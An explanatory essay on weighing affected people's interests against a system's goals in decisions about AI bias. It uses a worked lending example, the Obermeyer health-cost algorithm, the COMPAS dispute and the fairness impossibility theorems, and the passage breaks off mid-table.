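# Trading off affected people's interests and a system's goals in decisions about AI bias

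## What is being decided when someone decides about bias in an AI system?

Banks, employers, hospitals and governments use statistical models to sort people. A lender's credit model estimates how likely each applicant is to repay, and the lender approves those who score high enough. A city's fraud detector ranks people on benefits by how suspicious their files look, and investigators start at the top of the list. Most of these models are built with machine learning. The developer, who builds the model, gives a computer many past cases and their outcomes, and the computer finds patterns that link those outcomes to other facts on file, such as income or missed payments. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, then applies the patterns to new cases. The people the system helps make decisions about are its decision subjects.

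Such systems often give different results for different social groups. A bank's credit model may refuse women more often than men, and a fraud detector may send investigators to honest immigrants more often than to other honest residents. This is commonly called bias, and the argument about it is older than the technology. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) compares the argument with the work of psychometricians, who have studied the fairness of educational tests since the 1960s.

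When a deployer reduces a bias, the system may serve the deployer's goals less well, or members of another group may lose loans or jobs they would otherwise have had. Whether the reduction is worth these losses depends first on what kind of bias it is.

### Error, disparity and wrong

*Algorithmic Bias*, an encyclopedia entry (Birhane, 2026), uses "bias" broadly, for "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate performance or outcomes" along lines of race, gender or other attributes. But inaccuracy and injustice can each occur without the other.

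In statistics, bias is consistent error in one direction. Suppose a model estimates that members of a group have a 60% chance of repaying a loan, but 75% of them repay. The estimate is too low, and scoring more applicants will not average out the error. Mitchell and colleagues explain that this can happen in lending when records of past repayment cover only loans from formal banks. Immigrant communities, at least historically, borrowed more through informal channels, so such records omit debts that these people repaid. Anyone with the right data can check for this kind of bias without a theory of justice.

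In a looser sense, people use "bias" for any disparity, meaning any figure that differs between two groups, and many disparities are harmless. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, define bias as a violation of some relevant standard of symmetry, which makes bias very common. One of their examples is a prostate-cancer risk model that has a higher false-alarm rate for male patients than for female patients, a difference they recommend leaving alone.

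Most people who complain of bias mean a disparity that wrongs somebody. Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023), in *AI Fairness in Practice*, an Alan Turing Institute workbook for British civil servants, describe the wrong as a failure to respect people's equal moral standing. "Biased" is a moral verdict only in this sense, and neither an error nor a disparity is enough to establish it. The philosophers Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, argue that a statistically biased prediction can be morally unobjectionable, and that a prediction can be morally unacceptable without any statistical bias. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the second case by imagining a perfect measurement of crime. The data would contain no statistical bias, but crime rates would still reflect unjust social structures, including the way a society defines crime.

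The statistics also don't show what caused a disparity. In *Classification*, a textbook chapter, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) note that a gap in acceptance rates may come from a decision-maker's spite or from inequality in the surrounding society. They find both worrying, but in the first case the decision-maker is the one discriminating, while in the second the discrimination may be outside the decision-maker's control.

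### The choices that settle it

Developers and deployers usually make decisions about bias as part of other decisions. They decide what goal the system serves, what quantity it predicts, what data it uses, which groups to compare and by what measure, where to set the cutoff between yes and no, and whether to use a system at all. Each of these choices can widen or narrow a disparity.

Part of the decision is what goal the system should have. A bank may want profit where a public planner would want some form of social welfare, and more data will not resolve that difference. Fazelpour and Danks use the example of a university that predicts "student success". Its members may care about overall retention, the students least likely to succeed, repairing past injustice, or the return on the money spent. In politics, people with different values can sometimes back the same policy, but Fazelpour and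 Danks argue that they will almost never back the same model, because different values almost always imply a different function for the model to optimise.

The developer then chooses the target variable, the measurable quantity that the model learns to predict. It stands in for the goal and may fit it badly. Even "default" needs a definition. In the American credit data that Barocas and colleagues analyse, a person counts as performing badly if they have been 90 days late on at least one account, or have a new public record item or collection account. The university must likewise choose between predicting first-year and second-year grades. If minority students meet extra difficulties in their first year, a model that predicts first-year grades will count against them in a way that a model that predicts second-year grades would not.

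The data also reflect judgements. A lender knows who repaid only among the people to whom it lent, so its model is extrapolating when it makes predictions about the kind of applicant it has always refused. American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years. Mitchell and colleagues class that rule as a decision about how a person ought to be evaluated, which has little to do with accuracy.

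Someone must also decide which groups to compare. A lender that compares women with men, and Black applicants with white ones, can still miss a disparity that affects Black women in particular. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw analysed lawsuits by Black women that failed because the courts considered sex and race only separately. Deleting the group label from the data does not solve the problem, because, as Barocas and colleagues show, many features that are each only faintly correlated with sex can together reveal it with high accuracy.

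The lending example below uses numbers to explain the measure of disparity and the threshold. A threshold is the minimum score at which the system selects a person, such as for a loan or an investigation.

The remaining choice is whether to use a model, and for which actions. A lender that can only grant or refuse a loan has fewer ways to treat people well than one that can also offer a longer loan at lower interest. Barocas and colleagues think that if nobody can agree on an adequate target variable, it may be right to stop using machine learning for that purpose. All these choices apply to a single use case, meaning one system used for one purpose, on one population, in one setting. Fazelpour and Danks observe that the same code can be unbiased at one university and biased at another.

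### Goals and interests

A system goal is the result the system exists to achieve for those who run it or for the public, such as repaid loans or fewer wrongful payments. An affected interest is anything that makes a person's life better or worse and that the system's decisions can change, whether or not that person uses the system.

The people a system makes decisions about have the most obvious interests. The deployer also has interests, which in a commercial system largely coincide with the system's goal. The public has a stake in honest benefit payments and in whether whole neighbourhoods can borrow. Decisions can also affect people outside them, and Mitchell and colleagues mention the relative of a refused applicant, who may then find it harder to repay their own loan.

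*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) separates the decision-maker's loss from the costs that the same decisions impose on the people they affect. For the decision-maker, it assigns a cost to each combination of decision and outcome, such as a loan that is approved and repaid or one that is approved and defaulted on. For the people affected, it measures costs group by group. What should count as a cost to them is open to argument. One version counts every refusal, while another counts only refusals of applicants who would have repaid.

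Accounts like these simplify by judging each decision separately, which leaves out how a decision about one person can affect a relative. They also usually treat every refusal as equally bad. Mitchell and colleagues also doubt this second assumption, since refusing someone a loan for education will probably affect their life very differently from refusing someone else a similar sum for a holiday home.

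### A lender and two groups

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. Its model gives each applicant a score of 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. The scores are calibrated within groups, meaning that in both A and B, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 would repay, as would 60% of those with 0.6 and 90% of those with 0.9. The lender gains 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default.

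| Score | Group A applicants | Would repay | Group B applicants | Would repay | Lender's average result per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 450 | 200 | 180 | +0.7 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 300 | 180 | −0.2 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 60 | 500 | 150 | −1.1 |
| All | 1,000 | 690 | 1,000 | 510 | |

For an applicant whose chance of repaying is *p*, the lender expects to gain *p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 2, or 3*p* − 2, which is zero when *p* is two thirds. Valdrighi and colleagues call this the break-even point. In general, it equals the cost of approving a defaulter divided by the sum of that cost and the gain forgone by refusing a repayer, which here is 2 / (2 + 1). In both groups, the lender therefore approves everyone at 0.9 and refuses everyone else. With the cost ratio of 6 to 1 that Barocas and colleagues use for illustration, the break-even point rises to about 0.86, and the same people still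 get loans.

We can now calculate the standard measures by counting. In this example, the predicted outcome is repayment, and selecting a person means approving their loan. For any other system, its own predicted outcome and kind of selection would replace these.

| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group that would repay | 690 of 1,000 = 69% | 510 of 1,000 = 51% |
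| Selection rate | Share of the group that the lender approves | 500 of 1,000 = 50% | 200 of 1,000 = 20% |
| Precision | Among people approved, the share who repay | 450 of 500 = 90% | 180 of 200 = 90% |
| True positive rate | Among people who would repay, the share approved | 450 of 690 = 65% | 180 of 510 = 35% |
| False positive rate | Among people who would not repay, the share approved | 50 of 310 = 16% | 20 of 490 = 4% |

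The scores are right for both groups, so there is no statistical error here. There are still large disparities, and their size depends on whose viewpoint one takes. A loan officer, who knows the decision but not yet the outcome, sees the same 90% repayment rate for borrowers in both groups. Someone who would have repaid has a 35% chance of a loan in group B and a 65% chance in group A. Mitchell and colleagues associate precision with the decision-maker's viewpoint, and the true and false positive rates with that of the population under evaluation. No lender could make every measure equal at once with base rates this far apart and predictions this imperfect.

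The number of applicants harmed also depends on which refusals count as harms. If every refusal counts, the lender harms 500 applicants in group A and 800 in group B. If only refusals of people who would have repaid count, it harms 240 in group A and 330 in group B, and the gap between the groups falls from 30 percentage points to 9.

The false positive rates need more care, because the effect of a false positive on a person depends on what happens to the people the system selects. A fraud detector selects people for investigation, so a false positive is an honest person who comes under suspicion. If 16% and 4% were a fraud detector's false positive rates, honest members of group A would be investigated four times as often as honest members of group B, and group A would be the one with a grievance. In lending, a false positive is a person who receives a loan and does not repay it. The lender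 bears the loss, and group A's higher rate looks more like a benefit to the group than a burden. Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani, in *Bias and Fairness*, suggest looking mainly at false positives when an intervention is punitive, and at false negatives, the people wrongly passed over, when it is assistive. The same tool can be used in either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a score for the risk of reoffending that produces more false positives among Black inmates than among white ones. This seems unfair if a high score keeps a person in prison, but not if it brings them helpful services.

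A loan can pay for one borrower's training but leave another with a debt they cannot repay. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models how a loan affects the borrower's credit score, which rises after repayment and falls after a default. In this model, the score of a person with a 0.6 chance of repaying increases on average only if the rise is more than two thirds the size of the fall.

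Which group has the higher false positive rate also depends on which outcome is called "positive". Credit modellers often use the term for default, since that is what they are trying to detect. A false positive is then someone the lender refused who would have repaid, and this same lender's false positive rates become 35% for group A and 65% for group B. Group B now has the higher rate, although the loans are the same.

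Some philosophers hold that inequality on the right measure is itself unfair, while others take it only as a sign that something may be unfair. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, takes the second view of the ratio of false positives to false negatives. A different ratio for each group might mean that the decision-maker cares less about mistakes that hurt one of them, but it might also result from different base rates. For example, the lender makes 4.8 wrongful refusals for every bad loan in group A and 16.5 in group B, although it gave each kind of mistake the same weight in both groups.

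How people judge the table depends largely on why they think group B has 500 applicants at the lowest score and group A only 200. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) distinguishes two outlooks. On one, such gaps reflect legitimate differences in effort, talent or choice, and a lender is fair if it treats applicants of similar merit alike, as this one already does. On the other, the gaps result from systemic inequity in schooling, work and policing, and they call for intervention. Any intervention will reduce the lender's profit, which is now 490 units, reduce the loans that members of group A receive, or hurt the finances of people in group B who borrow and cannot repay. The lender therefore has to decide whether to change anything and, if so, who should bear the loss.

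## Is the system pursuing the right goal in the first place?

The lender's dilemma rests on the assumption that its model predicts the right thing. Suppose instead that the lender's records count as defaults many loans that borrowers in group B repaid late but in full. Of the 300 applicants in group B with a score of 0.6, 75% would repay, not the 60% implied by the records. Lending to all 300 would then earn the lender 75 units, instead of losing it 60 as the recorded figures suggest. It would also raise group B's selection rate to 50%, the same as group A's, so the apparent conflict between fairness and profit came from the error in the records.

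Researchers call this label bias. The label, the outcome recorded in the data, is a flawed measure of the outcome the deployer cares about, and it can be more flawed for some groups than for others.

### From purpose to action

A system's purpose affects a person only through a measurable target, a score based on that target, and an action based on that score. Somebody's interests can be overlooked at each stage.

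A system's purpose usually describes only what the deployer wants. For example, an employer wants to hire good staff, and giving applicants the fair chance they want is not part of that purpose, though the two goals may coincide.

No dataset directly records who is a good employee, so the developer has to predict something else. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sales job, where the employer could predict annual sales, how well the applicant will work with others, or whether customers will enjoy dealing with them. A model that predicts only annual sales leaves out how the applicant would affect colleagues and customers. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses the term "omitted payoffs bias" for cases where people care about things that the available labels only partly reflect.

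The score estimates the target from the facts on file, and those facts can mislead. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there catch a larger share of offences, so that person has probably committed fewer. If neighbourhoods have little effect on how people behave, that person is also less likely to offend again. But the police are more likely to arrest them again, so a model that predicts arrests will give them the higher score. In this case, adding the neighbourhood to the data makes predictions of arrests better and predictions of crime worse.

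Finally, the deployer acts on the score, usually by starting with the people who score highest. This makes sense only if the action does the most good for those people. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, gives the example of a college that predicts which students will drop out. Academic counselling would do far more for a student who is struggling with the work than for one who plans to leave for a start-up. The effect of the scores also depends on how staff use them. Narayanan cites research by Megan Stevenson, who found that risk scores in Kentucky benefited white defendants more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban counties. Within a single county, the two groups benefited about equally.

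### An algorithm that predicted the wrong thing well

The best-known case of a mistaken target comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that helped health systems choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million Americans a year.

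Outsiders can rarely examine how such products work. This team had the algorithm's inputs and scores, knew what it predicted, and could link the scores to medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm did not use race.

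At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. The developer had trained the algorithm to predict medical costs, and it did this well, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less each year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate cost predictions understated how ill Black patients were. To explain the gap in costs, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and childcare, and to distrust and bias in dealings between patients and doctors.

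To measure the effect on selection, the team simulated replacing the healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes this as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. That overstates what a new target could achieve, because the simulation used how ill patients actually were that year, which no model could know in advance.

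The team also trained new models on three different targets, which better show what a developer could do. The table shows what each model captured in the 3% of patients it ranked highest.

| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
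| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Whether the new target involves a trade-off depends on what the programme is for. If it is meant to help the sickest people, the model that predicts chronic conditions does better than the one that predicts total costs, and it also selects nearly twice the share of Black patients. If it is meant to find the most expensive patients, the top group chosen by the chronic-conditions model accounts for about a quarter less in costs than the group chosen by the cost model. Predicting costs made some sense, since the programme was partly meant to save money. But total cost was a doubtful target even for a deployer who cared only about money, because such programmes save money mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on things like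 primary care.

Doctors did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Picking those with the worst predicted health from the same groups would have given 26.9%.

### How well corrections work

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The new target reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found the same pattern in a nationally representative survey and reduced it with simple methods.

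A developer who has only the flawed label can sometimes get better results by leaving out some of the inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict costs, using a synthetic version of the hospital data that the original team had released to protect patients' privacy. One model used 150 facts about each patient, and the other used 128, leaving out demographics and past medical spending. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it enrolled more Black patients.

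Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label biases are fixable, but the replacement label may be biased too. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) discusses models that predict whether a doctor has diagnosed diabetes. People from minority groups with poor access to health care are less likely to have a diagnosis, so such a model underestimates their risk. A count of diagnosed conditions could have the same fault. For diabetes, at least, researchers can check diagnoses against blood tests. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) uses an American survey that measured people's blood sugar and asked about diagnoses. Adding insurance status to a model of diagnoses made it worse at predicting who actually had the disease.

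Crime has no equivalent of a blood test, and employers never see how the people they rejected would have performed. A mistaken target could also do serious harm in these fields. It is hard to say how common such mistakes are, but in a later handbook, quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that they had found algorithms aimed at the wrong target far more often than algorithms that missed the right one.

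### Does fairness always cost accuracy?

Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, uses the gap between target and goal to attack a common belief, that making a model fairer must make it less accurate. Cofone is a law professor, and the paper is a conference draft. Its main argument has six steps:

1. Deployers want to know things that they cannot measure directly, such as whether an applicant will be a good employee or a prisoner will commit another crime.
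2. Developers therefore train models on a measurable stand-in, such as resemblance to past hires, or rearrest.
3. When people report a model's accuracy, they mean how often it is right about the stand-in.
4. The stand-in can be wrong in a consistent direction about one group. American police, for example, are more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones.
5. A change that makes the model fairer but less accurate about the stand-in may therefore leave it just as accurate about what the deployer wanted to know, or make it more accurate.
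6. So a fall in measured accuracy does not show that fairness has a real cost, and there is no general tradeoff between the two.

This argument succeeds against the general claim, and the hospital algorithm is a good example of the fifth step, but it does less to settle any particular case. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025) apply the argument to COMPAS, an American tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. They find that fairness constraints do not necessarily reduce accuracy about reoffending. But nobody has a full record of who reoffends. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate later crimes in their study of 25,918 felony arrests, and which of their models did better depended on the relationship they assumed between neighbourhood and crime. Cofone grants in a footnote that a fairness adjustment could correct too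 little or too much.

Cofone also accepts that the tradeoff can be real if the target closely tracks what the deployer wants to know, the target is not biased, and the chosen definition of fairness does not itself involve accuracy. Credit scoring may be one such case. In the original lending example, where the records are correct, 60% of the group B applicants with a score of 0.6 would repay. Approving all 300 would equalise the selection rates but cut the lender's profit from 490 units to 430, and no better target is available that would avoid this loss.

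The condition about definitions of fairness is too strict. Cofone argues that equal true positive rates cannot conflict with accuracy, because a true positive rate is a kind of accuracy. But a model can be equally accurate for two groups without being as accurate as it could be. To raise group B's true positive rate from 35% to group A's 65%, the lender would have to approve about 254 of those 300 applicants and lose about 51 units.

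Approving these applicants would raise the lender's accuracy, which Cofone defines as the share of cases that a model classifies correctly, because 60% of them would repay. The lender would still lose money, since a default costs it twice what a repaid loan earns. Fairness conflicts with the system's goal here, and "accuracy" is a poor name for that goal.

Even if a lender cared only about accuracy, that goal would still conflict with equal true positive rates. The lender would approve everyone with a score of 0.6 or more, which gives true positive rates of 91% in group A and 71% in group B. It could close that gap only by approving people who would mostly default or refusing people who would mostly repay. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) proves more generally that when calibrated models predict a given yes-or-no outcome, better predictions reduce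 the net total of unfairness across three standard measures. Accuracy can still trade off against any one of those measures.

### What comparisons between groups miss

A system with a well-chosen target and equal results for every group may still not be worth having. Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning, now thinks the field has asked too narrow a question. Comparing groups shows how a system treats people relative to one another, but not whether it treats any of them well.

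The system may not work. Companies that sell hiring software often advertise that it has passed a bias audit, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let independent researchers check whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested Retorio, which assesses applicants on video, the same video scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. A tool that chose applicants at random could pass a bias audit and would be useless to the employer. Narayanan thinks such a tool would also demean applicants, who must perform for a machine to get a job. Employers mostly use these tools for low-paid work in shops and call centres, so the burden falls on poorer people, and auditing one tool at a time will not reveal this.

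The goal itself may be illegitimate. Even if COMPAS had the same error rates for Black and white defendants, courts could use it to justify jailing people for crimes they had not committed. People have long disagreed about whether a state may do this, and Narayanan takes no side. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson tried to weigh the harms by asking people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The responses implied that even a short detention is so harmful that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it.

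People may also have no way to challenge a mistake. In the Netherlands, officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, often on flawed data and with no chance to appeal. The scandal brought down the government in 2021. Making the rate of false accusations equal across groups would not have given the accused a way to appeal.

Group comparisons are still useful. The textbook that Narayanan co-wrote calls them "at best diagnostics", which can warn that something is wrong with a decision process but should not serve as constraints for a model to satisfy. In the hospital case, researchers exposed the mistaken target by comparing how ill Black and white patients were. If they had compared only costs, which the algorithm predicted equally well for both groups, they would have found almost nothing. An auditor who relies on the system's own target variable can easily miss what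 is wrong with that target.

### Testing a goal before balancing anything

Before asking how much of a goal to give up for fairness, a developer can check whether the goal deserves any weight, starting with whether it is legitimate. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered, and what would happen without the system. A private lender may pursue profit within the law, but a public body needs authority for its goals, and engineers who choose those goals for convenience don't have that authority. Narayanan thinks something like this has happened with organ transplants, where allocation algorithms have favoured getting the most benefit from each organ over other moral considerations, with little public debate.

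Next, the developer can check the target against a separate measure of the goal for each group. If the true outcome is too expensive to record for everyone, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest recording it for a smaller sample. If several targets are defensible, the developer can train a model on each and compare who gets selected. Watson-Daniels and colleagues analysed the released hospital data and found that switching targets could change more people's outcomes than switching between nearly equally good models of the same target.

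The system must also advance the goal better than what it replaces, and accurate predictions do not show that it does. The hospital programme rested on the plausible assumption that the sickest patients would benefit most from extra care, but predicting who is sickest cannot confirm it. Money spent on prediction might also do more good elsewhere. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, a welfare agency does better by helping more people than by getting better at identifying the neediest.

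The developer should then ask whose interests the stated goal leaves out. The lender's goal of "repaid loans" leaves out the refused applicants who would have repaid and the borrowers whom a default would harm. Ragnedda and Ruiu add the burdens that a system can shift onto the people it sorts, such as delays, paperwork and appeals.

It may be impossible to finish this work before building anything. Narayanan draws on a 1959 paper by Charles Lindblom, who argued that officials learn how much they value one thing against another only by choosing between actual policies. A bank may sincerely want both profit and fair access to credit, but not know how much of one it would give up for the other until it sees that equal selection rates would cost 60 units. These tests can give the bank reasons to reject a goal or a target, but they can't determine how much profit it should give up for group B's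 access to credit.

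## Why can the groups not all be treated equally on every measure?

Even with a sound goal, a good target variable and correct records, a lender cannot treat its two groups equally on every measure if their base rates differ and its predictions are imperfect. It can close some of the gaps between the groups by changing its decisions, but not all of them. Researchers proved this after a 2016 dispute about COMPAS, the American score for the risk of reoffending.

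### The COMPAS dispute

Most people booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, answered a COMPAS questionnaire, and the software gave them a risk score from 1 to 10. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of the scores. According to its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters matched scores from 2013 and 2014 with later criminal records. They counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

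| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate: share rearrested | 51% | 39% |
| Precision: among those scored 5 or more, share rearrested | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate: among those not rearrested, share scored 5 or more | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: among those rearrested, share scored below 5 | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because those who were not rearrested were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, "unequivocally" rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups, as the precision figures suggest.

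The two sides disagreed very little about the data. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, an article by a researcher who then took up the problem, says they were arguing about the right way to measure bias. The argument was old. Smola and Smola (2026) note in *The Pokémon Theorem* that by the 1970s researchers had proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and shown that the definitions could not all hold at once.

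### What cannot hold together

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the COMPAS figures with a short piece of arithmetic. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The number of true positives is TPR × *p* × *N*, where TPR is the true positive rate. The number of false positives is FPR × (1 − *p*) × *N*, where FPR is the false positive rate. Precision is the share of true positives among everyone selected, so the ratio of false positives to true positives must equal (1 − precision) / precision. Putting these together and rearranging gives:

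FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

The lender's false positive rate is 0.69/0.31 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.65, or 16%, for group A and 0.51/0.49 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.35, or 4%, for group B. If the lender gave both groups the same precision and the same true positive rate, the first term would still differ, and A's false positive rate would be 2.1 times B's. If a lender approves at least some people who repay, all three measures can be equal across the groups only when the base rates are equal or there are no false positives.

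The formula also shows how much of the COMPAS gap was unavoidable given the base rates. With equal precision and true positive rates, the base rates alone would have made the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because the tool also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were rearrested (72%, compared with 52% of the white ones). But the calculation assumes that arrests accurately measure reoffending, and any label bias in them distorts the base rates.

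Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

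They prove that all three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the features allow perfect prediction. In the proof, *p* is a group's base rate, *y* is the average score among its members who have the outcome, and *x* is the average score among those who do not. Calibration makes the group's average score equal its base rate, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*. If *y* is below 1, this rearranges to *x* / (1 − *y*) = *p* / (1 − *p*). The other two conditions make *x* and *y* the same in both groups, so *p* must be the same too. If *y* is 1, *x* must be 0, which is perfect prediction.

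The proof applies however the scores are produced, even if a judge or loan officer estimates risks by instinct. Developers cannot avoid its result by editing the data, either. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the base rates matched. The groups then appeared equal on the usual measures, but audit-study data still showed a disparity of about 10%.

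Equal selection rates also conflict with the other conditions. A group with base rate *p* has a selection rate of *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR. If two groups with different base rates have the same TPR and the same FPR, their selection rates can match only if TPR equals FPR, so the lender is as likely to approve a defaulter as a repayer. Smola and Smola give the general result for scores. When base rates differ, no informative but imperfect score can satisfy any two of these three conditions: the same distribution of scores in both groups, the same distribution among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for each score.

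The lender can still choose which measure to equalise. This table compares its current policy with two others that use the same scores. Each cell gives group A's figure, then group B's.

| Policy | Selection rate | Precision | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal precision: approve everyone at 0.9 (present policy) | 50%, 20% | 90%, 90% | 65%, 35% | 16%, 4% |
| Equal error rates: in B, approve everyone at 0.6 or more; in A, approve 472 of the 500 people at 0.9 and 103 of the 300 at 0.6 | 58%, 50% | 85%, 72% | 71%, 71% | 29%, 29% |
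| Equal selection rates: approve everyone at 0.9, and in B everyone at 0.6 too | 50%, 50% | 90%, 72% | 65%, 71% | 16%, 29% |

The odd numbers in the second policy arise because the scores separate repayers from defaulters better in group A than in group B. To match the error rates, the lender has to make worse decisions about group A than the scores allow, refusing 28 strong applicants at random while approving weaker ones. Smola and Smola found the same pattern in COMPAS data and two sets of American income data. Under equal error rates, the harder-to-predict group kept all the predictive power that a threshold could give it, and the other group lost any it had beyond that level.

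### Whom each measure protects

Equal precision helps people who rely on the decisions, such as a judge who wants "higher risk" to mean the same thing for every defendant. It also helps applicants, because a decision-maker who knows that a score means different things in two groups has a reason to treat their members differently. Kleinberg and colleagues give this incentive as one reason to count calibration as a kind of fairness.

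Equal true positive rates serve qualified people. The lender refuses 330 people in group B who would have repaid, and they do not benefit from the approved applicants being good risks. In the COMPAS case, equal false positive rates similarly protect defendants who would not be rearrested.

Equal selection rates serve a group's interest in getting its share of a good such as loans, whether or not each recipient would repay. Relatives and local businesses may also gain when more loan money reaches a neighbourhood. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates suit hiring and admissions but finds them hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

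The mathematical conflict is therefore partly a conflict between people. If the lender moves from equal precision to equal selection rates, 300 more people in group B get loans and the lender bears the loss. If it moves to equal error rates, the same 300 people get loans, but 28 of the strongest applicants in group A lose theirs. Whether the 300 or the 28 have the better claim to a loan is a moral question.

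Equalising some measures, however, helps nobody. Precision covers only the applicants the lender approves. Among those it refuses, 48% in group A and 41% in group B would have repaid. If the lender had to equalise this figure too, while keeping precision at 90%, it could approve at most 71 of the 200 best applicants in group B, chosen at random. Refusing the other 129 would raise group B's figure to 48%, but nobody in either group would gain a loan.

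*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proves that this is a general problem. The best decision rule that equalises both figures is unfair within every group but one, because it turns down some people while accepting others in the same group who are less likely to have the outcome. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) presents a method for making such decisions as accurate as possible. The method tolerates imperfect scores fairly well. If every score is within 2 percentage points of the truth, the groups will differ by no more than 4 points on either figure.

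### How much unfairness must remain

The impossibility theorems prove that some inequality must remain, but not how much. Elzayn and Goldin supply an equation for the amount. They assume that the score is calibrated overall, though it may be too low for one group and too high for the other. They then measure two kinds of unfairness. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups in how often people with the same score have the outcome. Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Their identity is:

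net miscalibration + net imbalance = mean squared error × difference in group prevalence

The mean squared error measures how inaccurate the score is. It is the average squared gap between each person's score and their outcome, counting repayment as 1 and default as 0. Someone with a score of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum by repaying or 0.81 by defaulting. The average over the lender's 2,000 applicants is 0.177. The difference in group prevalence is group A's share of the repayers (690 of 1,200, or 57.5%) minus its share of the defaulters (310 of 800, or 38.75%), which is 0.1875. The total unfairness is therefore 0.177 × 0.1875, or 0.0332.

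The lender's scores are calibrated within both groups, so miscalibration is zero and the whole amount is imbalance.

| | Average score, group A | Average score, group B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
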